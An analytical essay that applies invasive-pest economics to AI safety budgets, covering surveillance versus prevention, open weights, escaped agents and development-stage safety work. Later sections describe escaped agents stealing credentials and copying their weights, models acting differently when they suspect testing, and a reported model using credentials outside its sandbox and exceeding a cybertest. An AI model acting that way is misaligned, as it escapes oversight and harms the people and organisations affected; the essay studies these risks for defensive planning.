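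The papaya fruit fly is the only one of the four that justifies spending on both keeping it out and detecting it early. Spending $750,000 a year on keeping it out lengthens the gap between arrivals from a little over two years to more than 35. Without trapping, a fly that gets through can spread across 80,000 square kilometres in about a year before anyone is certain to notice it. Spraying costs $370 a hectare, so an average eradication would cost about $1.5 billion. Trapping, at $1.85 million a year, reduces the area the fly can reach before it is certain to be detected to about 1,700 square kilometres, and the average cost of eradication to around $31 million. The island example favoured a combination under the same conditions, with two cheap measures and a very expensive failure.

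Hawkweed is a European weed that is hard for untrained people to spot. In the model, it starts on a hundredth of a hectare and spreads by 10% a year, so it would take about a century to reach the 200 hectares at which people would notice it. Removing it then would cost $5 million, at $25,000 a hectare. A surveillance budget of $540,000 lowers the detection point a hundredfold, to two hectares, where removal costs $50,000. Prevention is much less attractive, because $100,000 a year adds only one year to a five-year gap.

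The case of fire ants looks similar. Each $3 million spent on prevention adds a year to a gap of four and a half years, while $6 million of surveillance halves the size of the infestation when someone finds it. Fire ants receive much more funding than hawkweed, partly because they occupy a far larger area.

### How much do the budgets depend on the estimates?

Kompas and colleagues varied each parameter up and down by 30% and recalculated the budgets. The spread rate matters most for hawkweed. If hawkweed spreads at 7% a year instead of 10%, the best budget falls from $1.47 million to about $1.05 million, and at 13% it rises to $1.62 million. Changing the eradication cost by 30% either way puts the budget between roughly $1.32 million and $1.58 million. The spread rate has little effect on the budgets for the other three pests. Fruit flies and foot-and-mouth disease would still spread very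 fast at a somewhat lower rate, and farmers often notice fire ants and fruit flies without any special programme.

The damage per infested hectare also matters surprisingly little, because eradication usually costs far more than a year of damage. The discount rate affects every budget. Better surveillance technology reduces the budgets for hawkweed, fire ants and fruit flies, but not the budget for foot-and-mouth disease, where the best amount of active surveillance is already zero.

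The foot-and-mouth prevention budget depends heavily on the trade loss. The model's formulas give a budget of $15.1 million, but this falls to about $6.6 million if the loss is 30% smaller and rises to about $22 million if it is 30% larger. The budget also depends on when outbreaks are assumed to occur. The model spaces them about 50 years apart, with a standard deviation of only about two years, so the first one is far off and heavily discounted. If an outbreak were equally likely in every year, with the same average gap, the best budget would be about $26 million. This second assumption seems more realistic because rare disasters seldom occur at regular intervals.

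The published advice to spend nothing on preventing fire ants is the least reliable of these results. Nobody knows how large the original infestation was, so Kompas and colleagues estimated it by running the spread backwards for ten years from the discovery in 2001, which gives about 34,000 hectares on arrival. Their formula then counts eradication costs only for infestations that have grown beyond their arrival size. This hardly matters for hawkweed, which starts out tiny, but for fire ants the formula assigns no removal cost to about 80% of infestations under the best plan. If those removals cost the same per hectare as the others and nothing else changes, the best plan becomes roughly $5.5 million for prevention, instead of nothing, and $3 million for surveillance.

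The model also keeps surveillance at the same level every year. According to *The economic benefit of time-varying surveillance effort for invasive species management*, theorists disagree about whether managers search too much, and search effort was held constant in the studies that suggest they do.

### Does a slow pest deserve a search?

It is sometimes right to ignore a pest that spreads slowly. Suppose that removing a hectare of weed costs $25,000 today. If the weed spreads by 10% a year, a manager who waits ten years has about 2.7 hectares to clear, at a cost of $68,000. Discounted at 3% a year, that is about $50,000 in today's money, twice the cost of clearing it now. If the weed spreads by only 1% a year, clearing it after ten years costs about $27,600, or $20,500 in today's money, so waiting saves $4,500. Delay makes eradication more expensive in today's money only if the spread rate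 exceeds the discount rate.

But the weed also does damage during those ten years. With a spread rate of 1% and a discount rate of 3%, each year of delay saves about 2% of the removal cost, or $500 per hectare. Waiting is cheaper if the weed does $70 of damage per hectare each year, but it is a mistake if the damage is $1,000, even though the weed barely spreads. A slow pest is therefore worth finding early if its yearly damage is greater than the yearly saving from delaying removal, and the difference covers the cost of the search. Kompas and colleagues add that some searches cost very little, such as asking the public to report sightings or using remote sensing that covers several species at once.

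The reverse mistake is to look only at this year's damage. Clearing the first hectare of hawkweed for $25,000 prevents more than the $70 of damage it does there each year, because it also stops the weed from spreading. Once hawkweed covers 50 hectares, it does $3,500 of damage a year, and removing just the five hectares it adds annually costs $125,000 a year.

### Deciding without knowing whether the pest is there

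In the Kompas model, managers are unaware of an infestation until they find it, and then they know its size. Real managers often have an empty trap and a few doubtful reports. They must decide whether to look harder, start treatment, or do nothing, and the right choice depends on how likely they think an infestation is.

*Optimal detection and control strategies for invasive species management* (Mehta, Haight and colleagues, 2007) models an agency that first chooses how hard to search for a pest and then, after finding it, how hard to fight it. The best search effort depended mainly on how easy the species is to detect and on its biology. Small populations are the cheapest to remove but the hardest to find, so extra searching could help most when it is least likely to succeed. In an earlier version, *Detection Strategies in Invasive Species Management* (2006), a lot of searching was worthwhile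 for very damaging species such as the emerald ash borer, but much less was often worthwhile for others.

How easily a problem can be detected can also change which treatment is best. *Optimally managing under imperfect detection* (2011) considers branched broomrape, a parasitic weed in South Australia. If detection is good and the weed turns up at an outlying site, the best plan is to fumigate the soil that year, which is expensive but effective, and then monitor. If detection is poor, it is better to deny the weed its host plants, which is cheaper but less effective.

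*Optimal control of an invasive species with imperfect information* (Haight and Polasky, 2010) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when the decision-maker can't see the true situation. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible situation, updates the probabilities after every observation, and uses them to choose actions. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken.

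*Monitoring as a partially observable decision problem* (Fackler and Haight, 2014) gives an example in which a site has no infestation, a moderate one or a severe one. A moderate infestation does 10 units of damage per period and a severe one does 20. Treatment costs 20, and an inspection that reveals the level of infestation costs 4. An untreated site has a 20% chance of getting one level worse each period, until it is severe.

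Suppose the manager knows that the site is clean and does nothing. One period later, there is an 80% chance that it is still clean. Then informal reports suggest that all is well. Such reports come in 50% of the time when the site is clean, but also 30% of the time when it is moderately infested. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the site is clean is now

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 87%

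so the good news has raised it by only seven percentage points.

In a version of Fackler and Haight's model where the manager can inspect a site before deciding whether to treat it, the best policy is to do nothing when the site is probably clean, treat without inspecting when it is probably infested, and inspect in between. If the only possibilities are a clean site and a moderate infestation, inspection is worthwhile when the chance of infestation is between about 50% and 75%. The range is narrow, even though the inspection is always right and costs a fifth as much as treatment, because inspecting is only valuable if the result might change what the manager does.

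The value of monitoring also depends on what the manager would learn without it. Haight and Polasky found that free, perfect monitoring lowered expected costs by 20–30% compared with no monitoring. When an inspection costs 4 units, Fackler and Haight put the saving at 7–9% if the manager has no other source of information, and at about 5% if public reports and the treatment work itself already provide some. A monitoring programme that looks excellent on its own may therefore add much less where users or neighbours already report problems.

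Fackler and Haight also corrected a mistake in the earlier study, which Haight had co-written. It had assumed that a monitoring system is always more informative if it is more likely to name the right level of infestation. But a test that always reports "infested" for clean sites and "clean" for infested ones is never right, and anyone who knows this can reverse its results to get the truth. In the infestation example, the less accurate system was sometimes the better choice, and having both available cut costs by about 1%. The saving is small, but people who compare monitoring tools by their accuracy scores could easily repeat the mistake.

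Three levels of infestation only crudely describe a population that may range from ten to ten million. Adding levels quickly makes these problems too hard to compute, so most such models have stayed small. *Prevent, search or destroy?* (Rout and colleagues, 2014) also uses only a few levels. *When to monitor or control* (Waring, Somers and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by tracking only the manager's estimate of the population and the uncertainty of that estimate.

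They find that monitoring is worthwhile when the estimate is very uncertain and the decision isn't obvious. In their simplest example, a control measure kills 60% of the pests and costs four times as much as monitoring. If the true population is probably within a factor of about 1.6 of the estimate, monitoring is never worth its cost. Greater uncertainty makes monitoring more attractive, but only for estimates in the middle range. A manager who can only say that there are between 10,000 and a million pests may still know that they need treatment.

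Waring and colleagues also applied the method to tropical fire ants on Ashmore Reef, off Australia. In their model, untreated ants multiply about 17-fold each year, and one treatment kills 99% of them at roughly five times the cost of monitoring. In a simulated run, the best sequence was to treat in the first year, do nothing in the second and monitor in the third. The manager doesn't need to monitor just after treatment, because it almost certainly worked and the population a year later is only about 17% of its original size. After another year without treatment, the population is nearly three times its original size, so the manager can't safely leave the ants alone for long.

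In further simulations with invented numbers, managers who could monitor usually had lower costs than managers who could only treat or do nothing. The two groups did about equally well when managers began with a large underestimate of the population. In this model, the decision to monitor depends on the manager's estimate and on how uncertain the manager believes it to be, so a manager who is confident that there is no problem has little reason to check, even when checking would reveal one.

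## Does AI risk behave like an invasion?

The best budget for controlling a pest depended on a few numbers, such as how fast the pest spreads and how large it gets before somebody notices. If similar numbers describe AI harms, the pest results may help decide where safety money should go.

No published work appears to apply invasion economics to AI. The closest is *Ecology of AI Agents*, in which Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use population biology to ask when a group of escaped AI agents would multiply. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes three indicators of AI risk from theoretical ecology, but uses them to assess risk rather than allocate money. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences between biological and AI risks matter more than the similarities, though comparing them can still help analysis. Economists have therefore derived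 their results only for pests, so any claim about which stage of safety work suits which AI harm is an inference.

### What the pest numbers become

| In the pest models | For AI |
|---|---|
| Entry rate | How often a release, theft or escape brings a new dangerous flaw or capability into the world |
| Size on arrival | How many users or copies the problem affects on its first day |
| Spread rate | How fast the number of misusers, copies or affected people grows |
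| Fixed loss | The harm already done before anyone could react |
| Natural detection point | How large the harm gets before users, victims or journalists notice it without looking |
| Undetectable period | How long the problem exists before even a good monitor could recognise it |
| Eradication cost | The cost of withdrawing, repairing or shutting down every affected copy |

AI risk differs most from an invasion in its size on arrival. The pests that Kompas and colleagues studied mostly arrive small, so searching for them can save a lot. A flaw in a popular chatbot may reach 50 million people on the day of release. Surveillance can shorten their exposure, but it can't reduce the number of people exposed at the start.

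AI failures, like pests, vary widely in how far they spread before anyone notices them. *Should Biological Invasions Be Managed as Natural Disasters?* (Ricciardi, Palmer and Yan, 2011) reports that when biologists first detected the spiny waterflea in Harp Lake, Ontario, there was one animal per cubic metre, or 9 million in the whole lake. A chatbot that gives believable but wrong medical advice could mislead thousands of people before anyone checks. Users would complain within hours if it insulted them instead.

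### A flaw in a model that the developer can withdraw

Suppose an update makes a chatbot occasionally recommend the wrong dose of a drug, which does $100,000 of harm a day. Users would notice after 60 days, a monitoring team would notice after five, and restoring the old version costs $200,000. Monitoring cuts the total cost from $6.2 million to $0.7 million. But if users would notice within six days, the team saves only $100,000.

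The natural detection point therefore matters most here. By inference, the pest results favour monitoring and response when a flaw is hard for users to see and cheap to reverse, just as they favoured surveillance on the island where rats were cheap to remove if found early. The same results favour earlier work when most of the loss is fixed, as in a leak of private data. Withdrawal may also cost far more than $200,000 if hospitals or banks have built their own systems around the new version.

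### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies on machines the developer doesn't control, so eradication is practically impossible at any price. *Optimal spatial-dynamic management to minimize the damages caused by aquatic invasive species* (2018) likewise assumes that a lake stays invaded forever once a pest gets in. This makes the cost of eradication the most important factor. Surveillance can still help warn potential victims about how criminals are using the model, but it can't remove the criminals' copies.

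The pest results would therefore favour the release gate, together with any upstream work that users can't undo by retraining the model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) supports a similar policy with a different argument. It recommends that developers should have to show a minimal risk of catastrophic harm before they publish a model. It also recommends giving users access to dangerous capabilities only through a controlled cloud service, so that the model can still be recalled. Restricting access can also slow defenders, since the method of release affects how quickly both they and attackers can adopt a model, as *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes.

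It is less clear how much one developer's restraint achieves. Horan, Perrings and colleagues (2002), in *Biological Pollution Prevention Strategies Under Ignorance*, studied the equivalent problem for shipping firms, any one of which might bring in a pest. If firm i lets it in with probability qᵢ, the chance that at least one of n firms does so is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

One firm's precautions against an invasive pest only matter if no other firm lets the pest in. Suppose that four other AI developers each have an independent 40% chance of publishing an equally dangerous model this year. The chance that at least one of them will is 87%, so a fifth developer who holds back prevents the harm in only 13% of cases. Horan and colleagues find that when there are many firms, the best policy is either strict controls on every firm or no controls at all.

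This probably understates the value of restraint in AI. Horan and colleagues model a single period and assume that a second arrival of the same pest does no further damage. But if the fifth developer's AI model would have come out first, holding it back gives software companies time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. The next AI model published may also be more capable, and so do further damage.

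### Agents that escape

An AI agent that escapes its test environment might obtain more computers and start further agents. Crawley and Tanaka describe how it could do this by stealing the credentials that customers use to pay for AI services, running downloadable models on hacked machines, or copying its own weights to an outside server.

In their model, N agents work together in each period on one attempt to gain computing power. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile, a fraction μ of the agents is lost, for example because defenders shut them down. The population grows if

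κ · p(N) > μ

Larger groups are more likely to succeed because they can divide up the work. A group may therefore die out when it is small but grow when it is large, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, the group size at which gains equal losses is

N₀ · ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

where β measures how much collaboration helps. In one invented case, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to replace their losses, so they die out. With a small benefit from collaboration (β = 0.035), a group of more than about 463 would grow, even though no single agent is any more capable.

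Under the formula, a better response could also help a lot. If defenders shut down agents 10% faster, the critical group size rises from 463 to about 950. If collaboration helps twice as much, it falls to about 86. Nobody has measured these quantities for real escapes, and Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion, not a forecast.

This harm depends mainly on the balance between spread and losses. Escaped agents thus resemble the papaya fruit fly, for which the best plan funded both prevention and surveillance. Pest managers usually have to remove even the last few survivors, but if the model is right, defenders facing an Allee effect would only have to reduce the group below its critical size for the rest to die out. This wouldn't work against agents so capable that each could replace its own losses alone.

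Defenders also have to be fast enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical study by two Federal Reserve researchers, finds that monitoring works only if detection and reaction together take less time than the agent needs to leave safe limits. In its example, a monitor detects a misbehaving coding agent in about 46 seconds and reacts in half a second, while the agent needs 100 seconds to leave those limits. If the agent moved slightly more than twice as fast, the monitor would be too late. A quicker reaction would hardly help, because nearly all the delay is in detection.

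### Slow harm from ordinary use

Some harm may come from millions of people using AI as its developers intended. In *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024) argue that such harm can emerge from long-term feedback between technology, inequality and collective decisions, which makes the risk of any one deployment hard to assess.

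Suppose that relying on AI slowly weakens students' writing. The natural detection point is again the most important number, this time because teachers may see the decline quickly but be unable to tell whether AI, phones or a new curriculum caused it. By inference, the pest results favour inexpensive measurement that covers many possible harms. This measurement should start early, because once every student uses AI, researchers will have no non-users to compare them with.

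Strict prevention is harder to justify, since nobody knows which uses to prevent. Waiting is also less of a problem than in a fast invasion, as it was with the slow-spreading weed, unless the harm done in the meantime is large. The case for acting early is much stronger if the harm is hard to reverse, as it would be if schools had lost the teachers who knew how to teach writing without AI.

### Developers release models on purpose

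Nobody benefits from foot-and-mouth disease, so the cost of preventing it consists mostly of inspections and restrictions. Testing a new AI model before release can also delay its benefits to users. If the model is worth $50 million a month more to them than the models they already have, a two-month delay costs them $100 million. The testing is worthwhile only if it reduces expected loss by more than $100 million plus the cost of the tests.

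Species that people introduced on purpose are a closer comparison to AI than accidental pests. Ricciardi and colleagues describe how the Nile perch, which people released into Lake Victoria, contributed to the disappearance of nearly 200 fish species found nowhere else. Pythons were sold commercially and were well established and spreading in the Everglades by the time officials decided to try to ban their sale, according to Knowable Magazine's *Predicting Biological Invaders*. In such cases, the benefits tend to come first and go to people who will argue against restrictions.

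A deliberate release gives the defender the advantage of knowing the date beforehand. Pest managers have to search all year for an arrival that may never happen, but a developer can limit a release to a few users at first and concentrate its monitoring on the weeks that follow. Knowing the release date doesn't help with stolen models or escaped agents.

### Attackers respond to the defence

Unlike fruit flies, human attackers study where the defences are and avoid them. An AI model that recognises a safety test may also behave better during it. The most direct result on this problem is Nagaraj and Lee's finding that detection should get no money if the attacker is capable enough.

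Their defender has a budget B and spends D of it on detection and the rest on prevention. The expected loss is

b₀ · e^(−D) + λ · (1 + δD) · e^(−2(B − D))

The first term is ordinary, reversible harm, which detection reduces. The second is irreversible, catastrophic harm, which only prevention reduces. Nagaraj and Lee call λ the attacker's capability, though in the formula it is simply the size of the catastrophic loss when nobody spends anything. The factor 1 + δD represents attackers who switch to the catastrophic route when detection makes other attacks harder. The best detection budget is zero whenever

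λ ≥ b₀ · e^(2B) / (2 + δ)

With B, b₀ and δ all equal to 1, a quarter of the budget should go to detection if λ is 1, and none should if λ is at or above the threshold of about 2.46.

Doubling the budget raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2. At a capability of 2.46, the defender with the doubled budget should spend about 28% of it on detection. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that defenders should cut detection sooner as attackers improve, but this holds only if the budget doesn't grow. If it does, zero spending on detection may just mean that the budget is still too small for a second measure.

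The theorem also assumes that detection does not reduce catastrophic harm. This is reasonable for a large payment that nobody can reverse, but less so for an attack that takes several days. If each unit of detection removes 63% of the catastrophic harm, compared with 86% for each unit of prevention, the threshold rises from 2.46 to 3.69. The threshold disappears only when detection removes 95%, which makes detection better than prevention even against catastrophes. The result is therefore fairly robust to this assumption, although the exact threshold depends on it.

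The threshold doesn't depend on attackers switching routes either, since it is still 3.69 when δ is zero. The evidence that switching makes detection harmful is weaker than it looks. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, heavy spending on detection raises harm through the undetectable route from 0.15 to 0.40 but cuts harm through the detectable route from 0.93 to almost nothing, so total harm falls from 1.08 to 0.40. Detection would do more harm than good only if the undetectable attacks were much worse for society than the example assumes. The example also gives the attacker a fixed amount of effort to spend, whereas some real attackers might give up.

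Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and leave it to others to fit them to real systems. In their examples, prevention mostly means removing an agent's ability to do something dangerous, such as making payments above a hard limit. The theorem therefore supports limiting such powers before paying for people to watch how agents use them, at least when one action could do irreversible damage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly advise giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. But the theorem doesn't compare training with release tests, and it is no reason for a developer to close a monitoring team that mainly deals with reversible harm.

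### One flaw in every copy

Pests spread from farm to farm, so most farms are still healthy when officials find the first infested one. But copies of an AI model share their flaws from the beginning. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing this year. If they fail independently, about ten will fail, and the total will almost certainly not exceed 25. If a single shared flaw determines whether they fail, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all will.

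The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, so a planner who only adds up expected losses would see no difference, as long as each failure does the same harm. But a company with enough staff to take over from 50 agents could easily handle the independent failures and would be overwhelmed by the shared one. Adding more copies of the same model doesn't help, and buying from a second developer may help less than expected. *Model Medicine* (2026) points out that contaminated training data can affect several models trained on overlapping data.

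AI monitors have the same weakness. If each has an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of r, Nagaraj and Lee show that averaging the results of N monitors leaves a variance of

(1 − r)/N + r

With a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 0.37, and a thousand reduce it only to 0.30. After the first few copies, the next dollar is better spent on a monitor that works differently.

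Dividing agents into isolated groups can limit the damage. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attack that started with a single agent reached 80% of all agents, but only 20% when they were in four separate groups. An attacker who could get into all four groups could again reach 80%, so the groups need separate passwords and suppliers.

Identical copies also give developers a large advantage that pest managers lack. A developer who controls the model can fix every copy with a single repair, so eradication can take very little effort when the model is recallable.

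### What developers learn from use

Most of the pest models treat quantities such as the spread rate as known and fixed. AI developers discover many flaws only when people use their systems, so a small amount of exposure can be useful.

Suppose a flaw in a new model would cost $10 million a month if all users had access to it. Releasing the model to 1% of users for the first month would limit the cost to about $100,000, and the developer could fix the flaw before the full release. Crawley and Tanaka propose a similar approach for groups of agents, called population pacing. A developer would gradually increase the number of agents in a controlled environment while measuring how much more capable the group becomes.

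This works only if the danger appears at a small scale. In their example, a test with 16 agents would look safe even though a group of 500 would grow. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published group tests on cybersecurity tasks have used at most 16.

Nagaraj and Lee give another reason past incidents can mislead. They argue that most recorded attacks come from criminals who want money and choose poorly defended targets. The attackers most likely to cause a systemic disaster want disruption and may choose the shared system that everyone depends on. A longer record of ordinary crime would therefore reveal little about these attackers.

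### When there is no later period

A lake's manager can still clean the pipes after zebra mussels invade, but some AI catastrophes might leave nobody to respond. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of lost control over AI. "Deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at enormous cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction.

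After a strict loss of control, response is useless and people can't learn from what happened to prevent the next one. A small yearly risk also adds up. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding a loss of control for fifty years is about 61%, and halving the yearly risk raises it to about 78%.

This is a strong argument for prevention, but monitoring could still be valuable if a catastrophe gave some warning. If it began as a bounded loss of control lasting several weeks, finding it in the first week could be worth more than any other safety measure. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the catastrophic event is instantaneous, so monitoring cannot catch it early. People who disagree about how quickly an AI catastrophe would unfold should therefore also disagree about how much to spend on detecting it.

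### Deciding without probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, and nobody has good ones for events that have never happened. Horan and colleagues had this problem with new invasive species, so instead of probabilities they use potential surprise, a measure of how hard it is to believe that something will happen. A value of 0 means that people can think of nothing to stop it, and a value of 1 means that they can't imagine it happening.

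The decision-maker then concentrates on what Horan and colleagues call the focus loss, the loss that attracts the most attention because it is both large and believable. A precaution is worth its cost if it makes this loss smaller or less believable. Compared with a planner who uses expected loss, this decision-maker spends more on disasters that seem possible, even if they are unlikely, and little or nothing on disasters that seem far-fetched, whatever their expected damage.

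The idea that decision-makers focus on large, believable losses may describe how people allocate money better than how they should. A danger that nobody has thought of gets no funding, and a vivid one may get too much. But the approach avoids one unwelcome result of the expected-loss model, in which giving up on precautions can be the best choice when there are many firms. Horan and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker with this focus might still regulate all the firms, though they admit that this is somewhat speculative.

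The model also supports holding every firm to the same standard. When one failure is enough to let a pest in, the invasion is only as surprising as a failure by the least careful firm, so extra care by the others achieves nothing. By inference, this argues for common rules on publishing dangerous weights, because one release makes them available to everyone. It is a much weaker argument for common rules on ordinary chatbot flaws, where a careful developer protects its own customers whatever its competitors do.

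## What does safety work during development buy?

A rule about publishing weights matters only once somebody has built a dangerous model. Safety work during development aims to make such models rarer, or less dangerous when they reach the release gate. Suppose a developer builds ten models a year, three of them have a serious flaw, and the gate catches 80% of flawed models. The developer then releases an average of 0.6 flawed models a year. Training that halves the number of flawed models cuts this to 0.3. It also avoids about one delayed launch a year, because the gate sends fewer models back for repair. If the gate caught 95%, the same training would prevent only 0.075 flawed releases a year, and much of its value might come from the avoided delays.

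Some safety work during development changes what a model can do, for example by keeping information about dangerous viruses out of its training data. Other work changes what the model tends to do, such as whether it accepts being shut down. Both kinds can make the model worse at ordinary tasks or complicate its training. Researchers call these drawbacks the safety tax.

### Leaving out dangerous material

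A language model first learns from a large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests the effect of removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon from this material. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models that relied on safety measures added after pretraining.

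Filtering pretraining data is useful for open-weight models because users can train away a model's refusals fairly easily but have to supply any knowledge it never had. But the attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the 500 billion tokens of pretraining, so a well-funded attacker could train the model on more, if they could find enough material. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt.

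Moonshot, a Chinese developer, filtered the training material for a far larger model to reduce its hacking ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed this ability rising during training and traced it to security material in the general data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the removed material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

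Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the increase since K3. It may not have hindered attackers much. If every attempt at a task had the same independent chance of success, the scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% per attempt without filtering and 43% with it. An attacker using the released model could then make up the difference with one or two extra attempts. But some tasks are probably too hard for the filtered model no matter how many attempts it gets.

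Attackers can also choose a different model. Moonshot reports that an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. Filtering Kimi therefore lowered the best score available to attackers among these open models from 90.5% to 85.7%, half the drop between the two Kimi versions.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The released model is still very capable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 was at the frontier of closed models in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

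Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find a memory error in order to fix it can already do much of what is needed to exploit it. Moonshot also started late. Its Kimi blog announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after pretraining, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking presumably remained.

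Safety work appears to have reduced the model's performance only slightly. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Measuring the reduction properly would require comparing the released model's score with the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

### Adding examples of good behavior

Pretraining text contains many stories and articles about AI that deceives people or seizes power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns to behave like the AI described in its training text. The study compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One version learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% invented documents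 added, which showed AI behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

The researchers then gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what its developers would want. The last column covers questions for which the researchers had created no documents.

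| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than filtering. One likely reason is that many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, while the filtered model's training data rarely described such a choice. The last column shows that the model had not merely memorised answers to the test.

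The safety work lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Tice and colleagues call this minimal, but some scores fell further. When they added good examples throughout training, scores on two reasoning tests fell by 11 points. When they added them only near the end, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 53% to 47%. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also suggest that the original training text had been tuned to raise scores on some of the tests, in which case adding almost anything might lower them.

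Adding the examples late looks like the better choice. After all versions received the same further training, the version with examples throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. A version that saw about a tenth as many examples, only at the very end, did so 15.2% of the time, and its capability scores fell by an average of about 2 points instead of 4.

The difference in computing time is even greater. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip. The late method adds only a billion tokens of training to a model already trained on 550 billion. At the same rate, that would take around 40 hours, plus the work of writing the documents. A developer can therefore try several versions without repeating the full training run.

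### How much does later training add?

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and on judgments about which of two answers is better. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same further training. The ordinary version's rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 34%, though some of that fall may be due to an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. With the same training and instruction, the version that had read good examples remained at 9%. How much the later training helped therefore depended on what the researchers had already done during pretraining.

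This comparison is biased against later training. The safety examples used in later training dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. The researchers also left out several methods that leading developers now use. The result shows that the effects of good examples can last through some later training, but not that good examples work better than the best later training available.

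The version trained on text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before later training, but afterwards it did better than the ordinary version. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behavior easier to train away. A developer who had judged the measure before the later training would have reached the wrong conclusion, so measures applied early in development need testing on the finished model.

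Safeguards outside the model also reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the safeguards against hacking lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. This loss and the loss from safety training were measured on different tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. But a developer can loosen an outside safeguard within days if it blocks too much, whereas restoring an ability that training removed may require more training.

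### Why did Claude's sandbox violations fall?

Anthropic reports a much larger improvement between two of its models. It tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

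This kind of behavior can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British test that allowed internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Better safety training could have a very large benefit if it caused the whole drop from 39% to 3.1%, but the two models differ in many ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above even Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. A more capable agent may need outside credentials less often because it can finish the job by permitted means.

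Anthropic's published description of the training doesn't help separate these causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between it and those for earlier models. The model may also have scored better because it suspected it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how such suspicion changes the model's behavior.

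A good score on this test also doesn't mean that a model is safer in general. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the usual outside safeguards, the model refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model tested.

To isolate the effect of a measure, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it. Training both versions from the start would be very expensive for a leading model, but a developer can more cheaply copy a partly trained model, give only one copy the safety training, and test both. The comparisons by Moonshot and by Tice and colleagues are more informative than Anthropic's because they better isolate the effect of the measure, although the effects are no larger.

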